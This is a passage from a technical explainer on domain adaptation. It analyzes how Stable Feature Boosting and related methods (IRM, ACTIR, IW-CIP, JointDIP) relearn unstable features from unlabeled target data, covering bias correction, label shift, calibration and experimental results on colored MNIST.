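The correction thus gives an estimated reliability of 96.6% for a cue that is right 70% of the time. When the two stable cues conflict, the joint predictor follows the weaker one with 94% confidence, although that cue is right in only 37% of these cases. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

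The joint predictor has counted the same evidence twice. The weaker cue multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the stronger one by 4, so the prediction should follow the stronger cue when the two conflict. Counting the weaker cue twice raises its factor to 49/9, about 5.4, so the prediction follows the weaker cue instead. This would happen here even without the bias correction, although the predictor would then be only 58% confident in those cases.

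Counting the copied cue twice at its actual accuracy of 60% would give a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is too small to outweigh the stronger cue. The correction makes the copy appear 76.6% reliable, so the joint predictor follows it. The correction therefore causes the entire drop in accuracy, from 80% to 60%.

X_U doesn't have to copy the 70% cue exactly. In the table, X_U matches the cue only some of the time and is otherwise random, and unlabeled data is unlimited.

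| X_U agrees with the weaker cue | True accuracy of X_U | Accuracy after correction | Accuracy of the joint predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 59% | 80% |
| 70% | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| 90% | 66% | 87% | 71% |
| 95% | 68% | 92% | 68% |
| 100% | 70% | 97% | 70% |

The loss starts abruptly, when X_U agrees with the weaker cue about 64% of the time. A slightly noisy copy of that cue can be worse than an exact one. At 95% agreement, X_U outweighs both stable cues even when they agree, so the joint predictor always follows X_U.

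Copying the 80% cue would not change any answers, but the corrected estimate would be about 1.20. The algorithm cuts this to 1, so the joint predictor would be completely certain of answers that are right 80% of the time.

Double counting is a familiar problem when several models vote on pseudo-labels. Wang (2026), in *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning*, points out that models with the same decision boundary add votes but no information. If three models each multiply the odds of a label by 4, their agreement raises even odds to 64 to 1 when the models are independent, but only to 4 to 1 when they are copies of one model. Wang varied how three models group the cases within each class. On three citation networks, this made their pseudo-labels 1.2 to 4.4 points more precise than those of three models that differed only in their random starting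 values.

### Is the correction robust anyway?

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* has an argument that the bias correction usually helps even when complementarity fails. Without complementarity, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels depends on X_U. Write e0(x) and e1(x) for the accuracies among cases with X_U = x, and Z for the difference e0(X_U) − e1(X_U). Proposition I.1 gives the share of cases in which a classifier that uses only X_U disagrees with the best such classifier. With the correction, this is the share of cases in which

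|Pr[Y = 1 | X_U] − 0.5| ≤ |Z − average of Z| / (2 × (e0(X_U) + e1(X_U) − 1)).

Without the correction, the numerator is |Z|. A variable is typically closer to its average than to zero, so the corrected classifier should usually be closer to the best one. This is plausible if the pseudo-labels are much more accurate on one class than on the other, because the correction then removes the part of the gap that is the same for every value of X_U.

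Eastwood, Singh and colleagues say that this is not a rigorous proof, and the copied-cue example gives two reasons for caution. First, the expressions in the proposition are only upper bounds, because the derivation drops the sign of Z. Both expressions come to 100% here, but both classifiers always agree with the best one, since all three follow X_U. Second, the proposition covers only the classifier that uses X_U alone. That classifier is as good as it can be in this example, and the combination still loses 10 points.

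The paper also cites a simulation in which the method worked although complementarity seemed to fail. In it, X_S directly influences X_U. Adaptation raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, close to the 90% maximum. The paper suggests that the violation was weak in the test domain, or that some weaker condition is enough.

The simulation's equations suggest a simpler explanation. X_U is the XOR of X_S and a noisy copy of the label, so taking the XOR of X_U and X_S recovers the noisy copy, whose noise is independent of X_S. This recovered feature is complementary to X_S, and the small neural network in the experiment can compute it because it receives both inputs. The raw X_U is independent of X_S in this simulation, so the correction would learn nothing from X_U alone and accuracy would stay at 75%. If this is right, the experiment provides little evidence about robustness to violations. Complementarity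 has to hold for the features that the network extracts, but not necessarily for the raw inputs.

### Weak anchors

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows why X_S must be informative by comparing two labels that are both unrelated to X_S, one equal to X_U and the other an independent coin flip. The stable predictor says 50% for every case under either label, although X_U determines one label completely and says nothing about the other. (The printed example has the two probabilities swapped.)

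A feature that was informative in training can also become uninformative at test time. If every guest at a party ate the chicken, knowing who ate it doesn't help distinguish those who fall ill from those who don't. The stable probabilities are still correct, but they are the same for every guest, so the method has nothing to learn from.

For a stable predictor that is calibrated, has accuracy a and is equally confident in every case, the divisor in the correction is (2a − 1)² when the classes are balanced. It is 0.25 for an accuracy of 75% and 0.01 for 55%. Chance variation in the average pseudo-label is smaller for the weak predictor, because its probabilities lie closer together, but the division more than makes up for this. With n target cases for each value of X_U, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about

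1 / (2 × (2a − 1) × √n).

For 1,000 cases per value, this is about 0.03 at 75% accuracy and 0.16 at 55%. True labels would give about 0.016.

Even so, an anchor with 55% accuracy can be worth using when the other conditions hold exactly. Suppose there are 1,000 red and 1,000 green images, and color agrees with the label only 10% of the time. By a normal approximation, the method finds the right rule more than 99% of the time, and accuracy rises from 55% to 90%. If color is unrelated to the label, noise has roughly a two in three chance of leading the joint predictor to follow color anyway. Accuracy then falls only five points, to 50%, because the anchor was already close to chance.

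The greater danger is that the small divisor also magnifies violations of the other conditions, and more data don't fix this. Suppose that, within each class, shape 1 is five percentage points more common among red images than complementarity implies. With a 75% anchor, the corrected estimate for red images is off by 0.10. With a 55% anchor, it is off by 0.50, which can make a useless color look perfectly predictive.

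Calibration errors also matter more when the anchor is weak. If a predictor has 80% confidence but 75% accuracy, the corrected estimate moves only five sixths as far from the base rate as it should. With 60% confidence and 55% accuracy, it moves only half as far as it should. An underconfident predictor moves the estimate too far, which makes color look too reliable. A 55% anchor is therefore more credible in a simulation, where the conditions hold by design, than in a hospital.

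### When the class shares change

Stability, a fixed Pr[Y | X_S], differs from conditional invariance, a fixed Pr[X_S | Y]. A conditionally invariant feature is also stable if class shares are the same in every environment, but it usually isn't if they change, which is called label shift.

Suppose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time within each class, and the share of class 1 rises from 50% in training to 90% in the target domain. Then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the target images have shape 1. The stable predictor still assigns class 1 a probability of 75% for shape 1 and 25% for shape 0, so the method estimates the share of class 1 as 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60%.

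This error spreads to the color predictor. If color agrees with the label 10% of the time, 50% of red images and 99% of green images have label 1, but the method estimates 14% and 70%. The adapted predictor is 70.5% accurate, less than the shape predictor's 75%. Always predicting label 1 would be 90% accurate, and the oracle 94.5%.

If Pr[X_S | Y] is fixed, one can recover the class share from the unlabeled images. Write p for the share of class 1. The share of images with shape 1 must satisfy

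0.70 = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p),

so p = 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class 1 is then about 96% for shape 1 and 75% for shape 0. With these updated probabilities X_S meets the stability condition again, and relearning color reaches 94.5%.

The update is wrong if X_S is a cause of the label. Suppose 75% of party guests who eat the chicken fall ill, as do 25% of those who don't. If 70% of the guests at one party eat it, compared with 50% at earlier parties, then 60% of the guests fall ill, and the original stable predictor is right. The equation above would give 90%. In both examples, 70% of cases have X_S = 1, so choosing the right estimate requires knowing whether the feature causes the label or the label causes the feature.

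Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, build this kind of correction into a full method for several labeled training domains and one unlabeled target domain. They call it the importance-weighted conditional invariant penalty, or IW-CIP. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on features whose distribution within each class is as similar as possible across the training domains. This step alone is an older method, the conditional invariant penalty (CIP).
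2. For each training domain, record how often the classifier gives answer i to a case of class j. Find the class weights for which these counts add up to the answers it gives in the target domain. The weight of a class is its share in the target domain divided by its share in training.
3. Train the features and classifier again with the same penalty, multiplying the loss on each training case by the weight of its class.

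In the example above, the weights are 0.2 for class 0 and 1.8 for class 1, so an error on a class 1 case counts nine times as much as an error on a class 0 case.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound for any classifier built this way:

target error ≤ weighted training error + error in the weights + deviation from conditional invariance.

The second term is the largest error in any class weight, averaged over the training domains. If the method estimates 0.3 and 1.7 in the example instead of 0.2 and 1.8, this term is 0.1, so the bound allows 10 more points of error. The third term measures how much the distribution of features within a class differs between the training domains and the target domain, as far as the classifier can detect. Nobody can calculate it in practice because it involves target labels. For linear features with Gaussian noise, it is provably small if the shifts between the training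 domains are varied enough. This requires at least about as many training domains as there are directions in which the features can shift.

A weak classifier also makes the weights less accurate. With two balanced classes, the factor that multiplies the errors in the weights is proportional to 1 / (2a − 1), where a is the classifier's accuracy, so it is five times as large at 55% accuracy as at 75%.

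IW-CIP does not use unstable features, so its natural benchmark is the best classifier that uses only conditionally invariant ones. By a second theorem, IW-CIP approaches this classifier as the training data grow, provided the weights and features are nearly right. In a simple Gaussian model, the gap between that benchmark and the oracle shrinks exponentially with the number of invariant features, so relearning the unstable features gains little when there are many invariant ones. When there are few, one could use IW-CIP to repair the anchor and then relearn the unstable features.

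In one simulation, Wu and colleagues trained on 11 domains where the two classes were equally common and tested on one where class 1 made up only 10% of cases. CIP scored 75.7% and IW-CIP 90.4%. IW-CIP probably did little more than always answer class 0, which would score about 90% in the test domain and 50% in the training domains, where IW-CIP scored 50.3%. Its test accuracy was still close to the best possible, because the three invariant features were weak. A calculation from the simulation's settings puts the best accuracy they allow at about 91%.

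In a test on rotated digits, where half of the images of one class were missing from the target domain, both methods scored 94.9%. When a classifier is already that accurate, using the class shares can improve its predictions only a little.

Correcting for label shift can also hurt performance when there is no label shift. In a simulation with equal class shares everywhere and no conditionally invariant features, a method that aligns the overall feature distribution between one training domain and the target scored 87.6%. With class weights estimated through CIP, it scored 54.3%. The weights were wrong because the classifier used to estimate them had no invariant feature to rely on.

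Changing class shares also cause problems for adaptation methods that have no separate stable predictor. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports tests on degraded photographs in which the mix of classes changed over time. With aggressive updates, an existing method, EATA, collapsed in four of eight runs, and its average error on clean photographs afterward was 67%. With cautious updates, it collapsed in none of three runs, and the error was about 19%.

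### Relearning without complementarity

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues leave conditions weaker than complementarity to future work. Some other methods don't require complementarity, but each needs something else to stay fixed.

JointDIP, also from Wu and colleagues, looks for features whose joint distribution with the conditionally invariant features is the same in a training domain and the target domain. In colored MNIST, red images with shape 1 are common in training and rare in the target domain, so JointDIP would reject color. Wu and colleagues prove, for linear features, that the selected features are conditionally invariant between the two domains if the classes are equally common in all domains and the invariant features have a different average for each class. The theorem allows the features to be correlated within classes, so it doesn't require complementarity.

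JointDIP discards a feature whose link to the label has reversed, though it may be the most informative one. In a simulation with such features, JointDIP scored 85.4% and CIP 81.8%, while a model trained on target labels scored 97.9%. The features in this simulation are independent within each class and the classes are balanced, so the conditions for relearning hold. Relearning with an anchor of 82% accuracy could in principle close most of the gap to the model trained on target labels.

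Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, consider domains in which the process that produces the label itself changes. Even the label's causes then have no stable link to it. Their example is a linear model with a numerical label:

Y = a·X_1 + X_2 + noise,

X_3 = Y + X_1 + noise.

The coefficient a changes from domain to domain, so a predictor that uses the causes X_1 and X_2 is unstable. But X_3 is an effect of Y, and a leaves a trace in it. Predicting X_3 from X_1 and X_2 gives (1 + a)·X_1 + X_2, and this regression needs no labels. If m is the predicted value of X_3, the best prediction of Y from all three features is

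m/2 − X_1 + X_3/2.

The weights 1/2, −1 and 1/2 do not depend on a, so one can learn them from labeled training domains and then estimate only m in the target domain. Stable Feature Boosting can use a stable cause to relearn an unstable effect, whereas this method uses an effect to relearn an unstable cause. This method also doesn't require complementarity, and X_1 and X_3 are dependent given Y.

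The model has to be linear, and Y has to produce X_3 in the same way in every domain, because otherwise the weights would change too. Y must also have at least one effect among the features. If the amount of noise in Y changes as well, this formula fails. Du and Xiang then use a similar formula that predicts Y only from its causes, X_1 and X_2, without the direct evidence in X_3.

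## How are a stable predictor and complementary features obtained from raw data?

Algorithm 1 starts from a calibrated stable predictor and a set of complementary features. In a table of hospital records, someone who knows how the records arise may be able to pick the columns for both by hand. In a photograph, no single pixel represents shape or color, so a network has to learn to extract both kinds of feature from the labeled training domains.

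### The training objective of SFB

In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a single network Φ has an output with two parts, Φ_S(X) for the stable features and Φ_U(X) for the unstable ones. One classifier, shared by all domains, turns Φ_S into the stable predictor. Each training domain also has its own linear classifier on Φ_U. The log-odds rule from Theorem 4.4 combines the two into a joint predictor for that domain. Training minimizes the sum, over the training domains, of

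loss of the stable predictor + loss of the joint predictor + λ_S × instability + λ_C × dependence.

The weights λ_S and λ_C set how much the two penalties count. What each term does is easiest to see by leaving it out.

- Without the loss of the stable predictor, Φ_S could be a constant. A constant satisfies both penalties perfectly, and it tells Algorithm 1 nothing.
- Without the loss of the joint predictor, the network would have no reason to extract color at all. Since each domain has its own classifier on Φ_U, color can count for more where it agrees with the label 90% of the time than where it agrees 80% of the time, and the training labels show how much.
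- Without the instability penalty, color would enter Φ_S, because it lowers the training loss.
- Without the dependence penalty, Φ_U could carry a copy of a stable cue. That is the situation in which the joint predictor's accuracy fell from 80% to 70% in the example of the "feverish" note.

After training, SFB discards the domain-specific classifiers and keeps Φ_U. In the target domain, Algorithm 1 uses the pseudo-labels to fit a new classifier on Φ_U.

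### Invariant risk minimization as the instability penalty

SFB's default penalty comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built colored MNIST. They call a predictor invariant if it combines a representation of the input with a single classifier that is optimal in every domain. Under cross-entropy, the optimal classifier outputs the probability of the label given the representation, so the representation has to be a stable feature. In colored MNIST, shape meets this condition but color does not.

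Taken literally, the condition requires one optimization inside another, because each candidate representation requires finding the best classifier in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a simpler approach, penalizing the distance between the shared classifier and each domain's best one, fails. If a representation shrinks color to a thousandth of its size, the best classifier in each domain gives it a correspondingly larger weight. The distance therefore grows as color fades and falls to zero only when color is gone entirely, so training, which proceeds in small steps, would be pushed away from that point.

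IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, multiplies the predictor's log-odds by a number w and computes the slope of each domain's loss with respect to w at w = 1. The penalty is the square of this slope. Suppose a predictor has learned color from the pooled training data and answers with 85% confidence. It is overconfident in the 80% domain and underconfident in the 90% domain, so the slopes are about +0.087 and −0.087, and the penalty is 0.0075 in each. A predictor that uses shape with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both.

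These penalties are tiny compared with the losses. A predictor that has learned both shape and color from the pooled data has a cross-entropy of 0.71, summed over the two domains, and a penalty of only 0.0067. Shape alone has a cross-entropy of 1.12, so the weight λ_S has to be at least about 60 before shape alone has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues tried weights from 50 to 5,000 on colored MNIST.

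SFB was also tested with three other penalties in place of IRM. V-REx penalizes the variance of the loss across domains, EQRM is the quantile method of Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, and CLOvE penalizes poor calibration within each training domain. After adaptation, SFB was about equally accurate on colored MNIST with IRM, V-REx and EQRM, and less accurate with CLOvE. The differences could be larger on real data. In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the label noise has variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, so even the correct stable predictor has twice the squared error in the second domain. V-REx would penalize the predictor for this difference, but IRM would not.

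### The dependence penalty and ACTIR

The other penalty comes from a method called ACTIR. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, wanted a predictor that works in every domain and can also adapt quickly to a new one. If A is the output based on the stable features and B the output based on the unstable ones, their penalty is the size of

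average of A × (B − average of B within the same class).

This is the covariance of A and B within each class, averaged over the classes. It is zero if A and B are independent within each class, and it takes much less computation than a full test of independence.

However, a penalty of zero does not prove independence. For example, positive covariance in one class can cancel negative covariance in the other. This happens in the simulation from the previous section in which X_S directly influences X_U. Within each class, the raw X_S and X_U are strongly correlated, but in opposite directions and by equal amounts, so the penalty is zero even though complementarity fails. Penalizing each class's covariance separately would catch this case.

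ACTIR assumes that the label causes the features, as an animal's species determines its outline. A method that predicts a label only from its causes would then have no features to use. Jiang and Veitch also assume that a hidden factor, such as the background, shapes the image, and that this factor and the label share a hidden common cause, such as the country where the photographer worked. Only the distribution of the common cause may differ between domains. The part of the image that the hidden factor doesn't affect must not influence the part it does, so one can swap the animal without changing the background. From these assumptions they prove that, within each class, a predictor based only on the animal is independent of any quantity based only on the background.

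For each domain e, ACTIR predicts the log-odds

g(X) + M^e h(X),

where g is the same in every domain and only the weights M^e vary. It has no separate instability penalty. The idea is that whatever changes between domains has to end up in h, because g cannot change. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that these constraints do not guarantee that g and h recover the two parts of the image.

In a new domain, ACTIR refits its linear layer on a few labeled examples. It needs true labels because it fits the adjustment by minimizing the joint loss, and with pseudo-labels drawn from g, the best adjustment would be zero, as shown earlier. In a simulation with one stable and one unstable feature, ten labeled examples raised accuracy from 74.8% to 89.3%, and on colored MNIST they raised it from 70.3% to 85.3%. Someone who can get ten labels in the target domain may therefore prefer ACTIR, since it does not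 depend on calibration or on estimated pseudo-label accuracies.

SFB uses ACTIR's dependence penalty without its causal assumptions, and can pair it with any instability penalty. The difference matters in the simulation where X_S causes the label and also influences X_U. The fixed ACTIR predictor was 43.5% accurate there, far below SFB's stable predictor, which was trained with the IRM penalty. ACTIR probably failed mainly because X_S directly influences X_U, which ACTIR assumes doesn't happen. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues instead attribute the failure to ACTIR's assumption that the label causes the features, but colored MNIST also violates that assumption, and ACTIR still found a reasonable predictor there.

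### Calibrating the anchor

The bias correction needs a calibrated stable predictor, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number T. According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), the standard way to choose T is to minimize the cross-entropy on labeled validation data. If a predictor is 80% confident but right 75% of the time, its log-odds are 1.39 and should be 1.10, so T is about 1.26. Dividing by T never changes which class is most likely. Because T is the same for every case, temperature scaling cannot correct a predictor that is overconfident about some cases and underconfident about others.

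Eastwood, Singh and colleagues choose T to minimize the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. On colored MNIST, they compute it on the two training domains.

If f_S equals Pr[Y | X_S] exactly, it is calibrated wherever X_S is stable, so its calibration should in principle carry over to the target domain. But a predictor can be calibrated in training without equaling Pr[Y | X_S]. Suppose it is 75% confident about every digit, but is right on 90% of neat digits and 60% of sloppy ones. If the two kinds are equally common in training, no calibration test on the pooled data will find a fault. In a target domain where 80% of the digits are sloppy, the predictor is right only 66% of the time but is still 75% confident. If Φ_S retains a little color information, it causes a similar error, which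 is larger when the correlation between color and label reverses.

For ordinary networks, a temperature fitted on one kind of data can work badly on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models that classify images of the Earth's surface. Under moderately heavy cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clean images and 0.400 without it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibration methods of this kind helped image classifiers on familiar data, but lost their effect as the shift grew and sometimes made calibration worse. Averaging several separately trained networks appears to work better under shift, according to a 2019 study by Ovadia and co-authors that *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarizes.

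These networks use every available feature, so a stable predictor's calibration should degrade less than theirs in the target domain. It is hard to tell how much less in practice, because measuring calibration there requires target labels.

### Too few training domains

IRM can reject color only if color's link to the label varies between the training domains. If color agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, it would look as stable as shape. For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, varies the strength of the misleading correlations between training sets. Without any domain information, the problem can't be solved, as Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*. In a dataset where color and digit go together, either could be the misleading feature, depending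 on whether the task is to name the digit or the color, and the images don't show which task is intended.

IRM needs many training domains when there are many unstable features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model with linear predictors, normally distributed features and unlimited data from each domain. In this model, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more training domains than unstable features. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features.

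Suppose, for example, that color and background are both unstable features. Color's link to the label has a strength of 1 in one training domain and 3 in another, while background's has a strength of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both domains, so IRM would accept it. A third domain where both strengths are 1 would reveal that the sum is unstable, because its strength there is only 2. Colored MNIST has two training domains and one unstable feature, so it is within this limit. Photographs have many unstable features, but most benchmarks have only three or four training domains.

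*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for IRM covers only linear models with sufficiently diverse training domains. For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRM objective and behaves like the stable predictor on almost all training data. In domains sufficiently unlike the training domains, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and its accuracy is close to zero where the link between the unstable features and the label reverses. They prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Still, a low IRM loss on the training domains is weak evidence that a predictor is stable.

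PACS is a set of images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. When Jiang and Veitch trained on the other three styles and tested on sketches, ACTIR was 62.1% accurate and ordinary training 65.4%. They suspect that the training styles were not diverse enough. All three have color, while sketches have none.

### Models that fit the training data exactly

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified" because the training data covers only some of the domains and has finitely many examples from each. The finite number of examples matters most for large networks, which can fit every training example perfectly, including the mislabeled ones.

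Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that this can make invariance impossible to learn. They use linear classifiers, two training domains, a stable signal and an unstable one whose strength varies by domain. For any two samples of more than 65 examples, they show that there are settings of the problem in which three things hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

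1. Some classifier fits all the training data with a clear margin.
2. A different procedure, which does not fit the data exactly, learns a classifier whose error is as low as one likes in every domain.
3. Every learned classifier that fits all the training data with a margin has an error of at least 50% in some domain.

In these settings, some classifier is stable and fits the training data perfectly, but no learning method can reliably distinguish it from the unstable ones. This is because, with far more dimensions than examples, the useful part of a learned classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples. To classify every example correctly, the classifier must put a certain total weight on the examples from the domain with the strong unstable signal, and that signal then adds up in the classifier.

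The theorem covers particular settings, generally ones with an unstable signal stronger than the stable one or with few examples from one domain, so it does not apply to every large model. But in a simulation with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, IRM, V-REx and three other methods behaved as the theorem suggests. They were more robust than ordinary training when the data had few dimensions, but lost this advantage as the number of dimensions grew and they began to fit the data exactly.

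Wald and colleagues propose a two-stage fix. They first train one classifier per domain on half of the data, without any penalty. They then use the other half to choose the two weights that combine these classifiers, under an invariance constraint. A model with only two adjustable weights cannot memorize hundreds of examples, so the constraint remains effective. The same approach would suit SFB, where a large network could learn the features and a small classifier could then be trained on held-out data with the instability penalty.

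On colored MNIST, SFB presumably avoids the problem by stopping early. Training takes 600 steps, and the first 400 use no penalty. A quarter of the labels are random, so a network that fitted them all would have memorized individual images. More generally, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 often fails to achieve invariance and overfits to a few training domains. To address this, the paper extends the penalty to artificial variations of these domains.

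A predictor's answers may be invariant only because of its last layer, while its inner layers still encode unstable features. Bao and colleagues trained a classifier on colored MNIST whose answers ignored color, then reused its inner layers for a related task. The new classifier relied on color again and did no better than guessing when the link between color and label reversed. SFB is less vulnerable to this problem because its bias correction depends only on the stable predictor's output, which can be invariant even when the inner layers are not.

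### Settings chosen with target labels

λ_S, the learning rate and the number of training steps are hard to choose on colored MNIST. Keeping the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out training data would select a predictor that uses color. Holding out a whole domain is better in general, but colored MNIST has only two training domains, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

On colored MNIST, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues followed the custom for the dataset and picked the training settings by accuracy on labeled images from the test domain. They also used test accuracy to choose the range of settings to try, which they call "far from ideal". They chose the settings for the adaptation step on the training domains. They set λ_C, the weight on the dependence penalty, to 0 because shape and color are complementary by construction. The experiment therefore shows what SFB can do when someone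 already knows how strong the instability penalty should be, and it does not test the dependence penalty.

The simulation with a direct influence of X_S on X_U has a milder version of this problem. The settings came from a separate validation domain, but the unstable link there was reversed, much as in the test domain. A user with a truly new domain would not have such a validation domain.

Poorly tuned baselines can also make a robust method look better than it is. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from five hospitals, Jiang and Veitch reported 77.7% accuracy for ACTIR and about 71% for both ordinary training and IRM. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its original value and trained for one pass through the data instead of 25. Ordinary training and IRM then both reached 90.2%, a gain nearly three times as large as ACTIR's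 original lead. The researchers did not retune ACTIR, which might also have improved.

### Invariant learning and large pretrained models

The networks in the PACS and Camelyon17 experiments had learned general visual features from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Much larger models are now available as a starting point. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 98.6% over the four PACS styles with ordinary training of a linear classifier on features from the large version of CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text. The older ImageNet network reached 78.0% with ordinary training in Jiang and Veitch's experiments. The 2025 paper's own method, which gives the classifier information about each image's domain, raised accuracy by 1.4 points with the small version of another model, DINOv2, and by nothing with the large CLIP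 model.

These numbers leave almost no room for an invariance penalty to improve results on PACS. They are also partly due to exposure, since a model trained on web images has probably seen many sketches and cartoons. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) concludes that methods for generalizing across domains were highly effective in the ImageNet era, but today's large models already do well on such benchmarks without them.

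However, ordinary training on one set of domains can evidently undo the stability of pretrained features. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) starts from a medical imaging model whose features are already stable across domains. Continuing to train the whole model, or only its later layers, in the ordinary way gave clearly worse results on every dataset than the paper's own method, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

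For relearning unstable features, the most promising approach may be to freeze a large pretrained model and learn only the split into Φ_S and Φ_U on top of it. A small classifier is less able to memorize the training data, which removes the obstacle that Wald and colleagues describe. Learning the split would still require training domains in which the link between the unstable features and the label varies, because the frozen features encode both the animal in a photograph and its background.

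## How much accuracy has been recovered in experiments?

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues tested SFB on two simulations and three image datasets. In each test they compared the stable predictor's accuracy in the target domain with the accuracy after relearning the unstable features from unlabeled data. Relearning added 14 to 18 points in the simulations and on colored MNIST, but only about 2 points on PACS and half a point on Camelyon17.

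### Colored MNIST

The reported accuracy is the average over ten training runs of a small network, each with a different random seed, measured in the test domain, where color agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.9% |
| IRM | 69.7% |
| SFB before adaptation | 70.6% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 72.1% |
| SFB after adaptation | 88.1% |
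| Oracle (training with target labels) | 89.9% |

Adaptation recovered 17.5 points (91%) of the 19.3-point accuracy gap between the stable predictor and the oracle. The best of the eight methods tested without adaptation, V-REx, scored 71.6%. The newer method in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reaches 72.8%, almost the same as a network trained on grayscale images (73.1%). Better invariant training could not close the gap, because no predictor that uses shape alone can exceed 75%.

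In this domain, reversing the label that color suggests gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the best rule ignores shape. SFB therefore only has to discover that color has reversed and that it predicts the label better than shape does. A simpler method would do just as well. It would give every red image the label that the stable predictor gives most red images, do the same for green, and score 90%. Where color agrees with the label 60% of the time, this method would score 60%, while SFB should fall back on shape. The result at 10% agreement can't distinguish the two methods, so the paper's results at other levels of agreement are a better test of how SFB weighs the features.

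The 88.1% also depends on having a stable predictor, and it came from the settings that worked best on labeled test images. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) instead selects settings by accuracy on a held-out training domain. With those settings, IRM scored 10.0% and V-REx 9.9% in the domain with reversed color, so both had learned color and ignored shape. This test is harsh because it leaves IRM only one domain to train on. But if SFB had started from such a predictor, its pseudo-labels would have been based on color, and relearning from them would have reinforced the reliance on color.

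### What each step adds

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues also switched parts of the method on and off. In the table, a round is one pass of relearning. Each round after the first uses the joint predictor's outputs from the previous round as pseudo-labels.

| Bias correction | Stable predictor calibrated | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | | | 70.6% |
| No | No | 1 | 78.0% |
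| No | Yes | 1 | 80.6% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 83.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 84.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 87.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 88.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 88.7% |
| Adaptation with true target labels | | | 89.0% |

The results with one round have standard errors of two to three points. The 5.4-point gain from bias correction is probably real, but the further 1.5 points from calibration could be chance. Calibrating the unstable predictor as well, so that its probabilities match the pseudo-labels, lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 84.4%.

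Without the correction, most of the gain from 70.6% to 78.0% probably comes from images where the stable predictor is unsure. In the worked example with two colors, uncorrected color never changed an answer, because shape always had 75% confidence. A real network's confidence varies from digit to digit. For a red image, uncorrected color gives odds of about 2 to 3 for label 1, which is enough to change the answer when the stable predictor puts the probability of label 1 between 50% and 60%.

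The gain from extra rounds is harder to explain. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues reason that more accurate pseudo-labels make better use of a limited sample, but sampling noise can't plausibly lower accuracy by five points here. They adapt on batches of 2,048 images, about 1,000 of each color, so by the formula for weak anchors the corrected estimate for a color has a standard error of about 0.04. The true share of label 1 among red images is 0.10, and the estimate would have to rise to about 0.25 before shape determined the predictions again.

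A more likely cause is that the first round gives color too little weight. The anchor may be miscalibrated in the new domain, and the color classifier trains for only 5 to 20 steps. Later rounds make the color predictions more certain, which does not reduce accuracy when color should decide every answer. The researchers chose the number of rounds on the training domains, where color is also the stronger feature, so their selection did not penalize trusting color too much. At other levels of agreement, where color should sometimes be ignored, SFB scored at most about two points below IRM.

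They also replaced the IRM penalty with three others, using five rounds each time.

| Stability penalty | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 70.6% | 88.7% |
| V-REx | 72.5% | 88.7% |
| EQRM | 69.0% | 88.2% |
| CLOvE | 67.0% | 77.0% |

The stable predictors trained with IRM, V-REx and EQRM differed in accuracy by up to 3.5 points, but the adapted predictors differed by only 0.5. This fits the theory, in which a weaker stable predictor needs more unlabeled data but leads to the same adapted predictor.

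CLOvE's average of 77.0% hides at least one failure. Its standard error is 6.6 points over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. No run can score much above 90%, so at least one must have ended below 50%. By the same reasoning, at least one of the CLOvE stable predictors was only about 50% accurate or worse before adaptation. It had probably absorbed some color. (If the paper's "standard errors" are really standard deviations, the runs were much closer together and this argument fails.)

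### A simulation that should have failed

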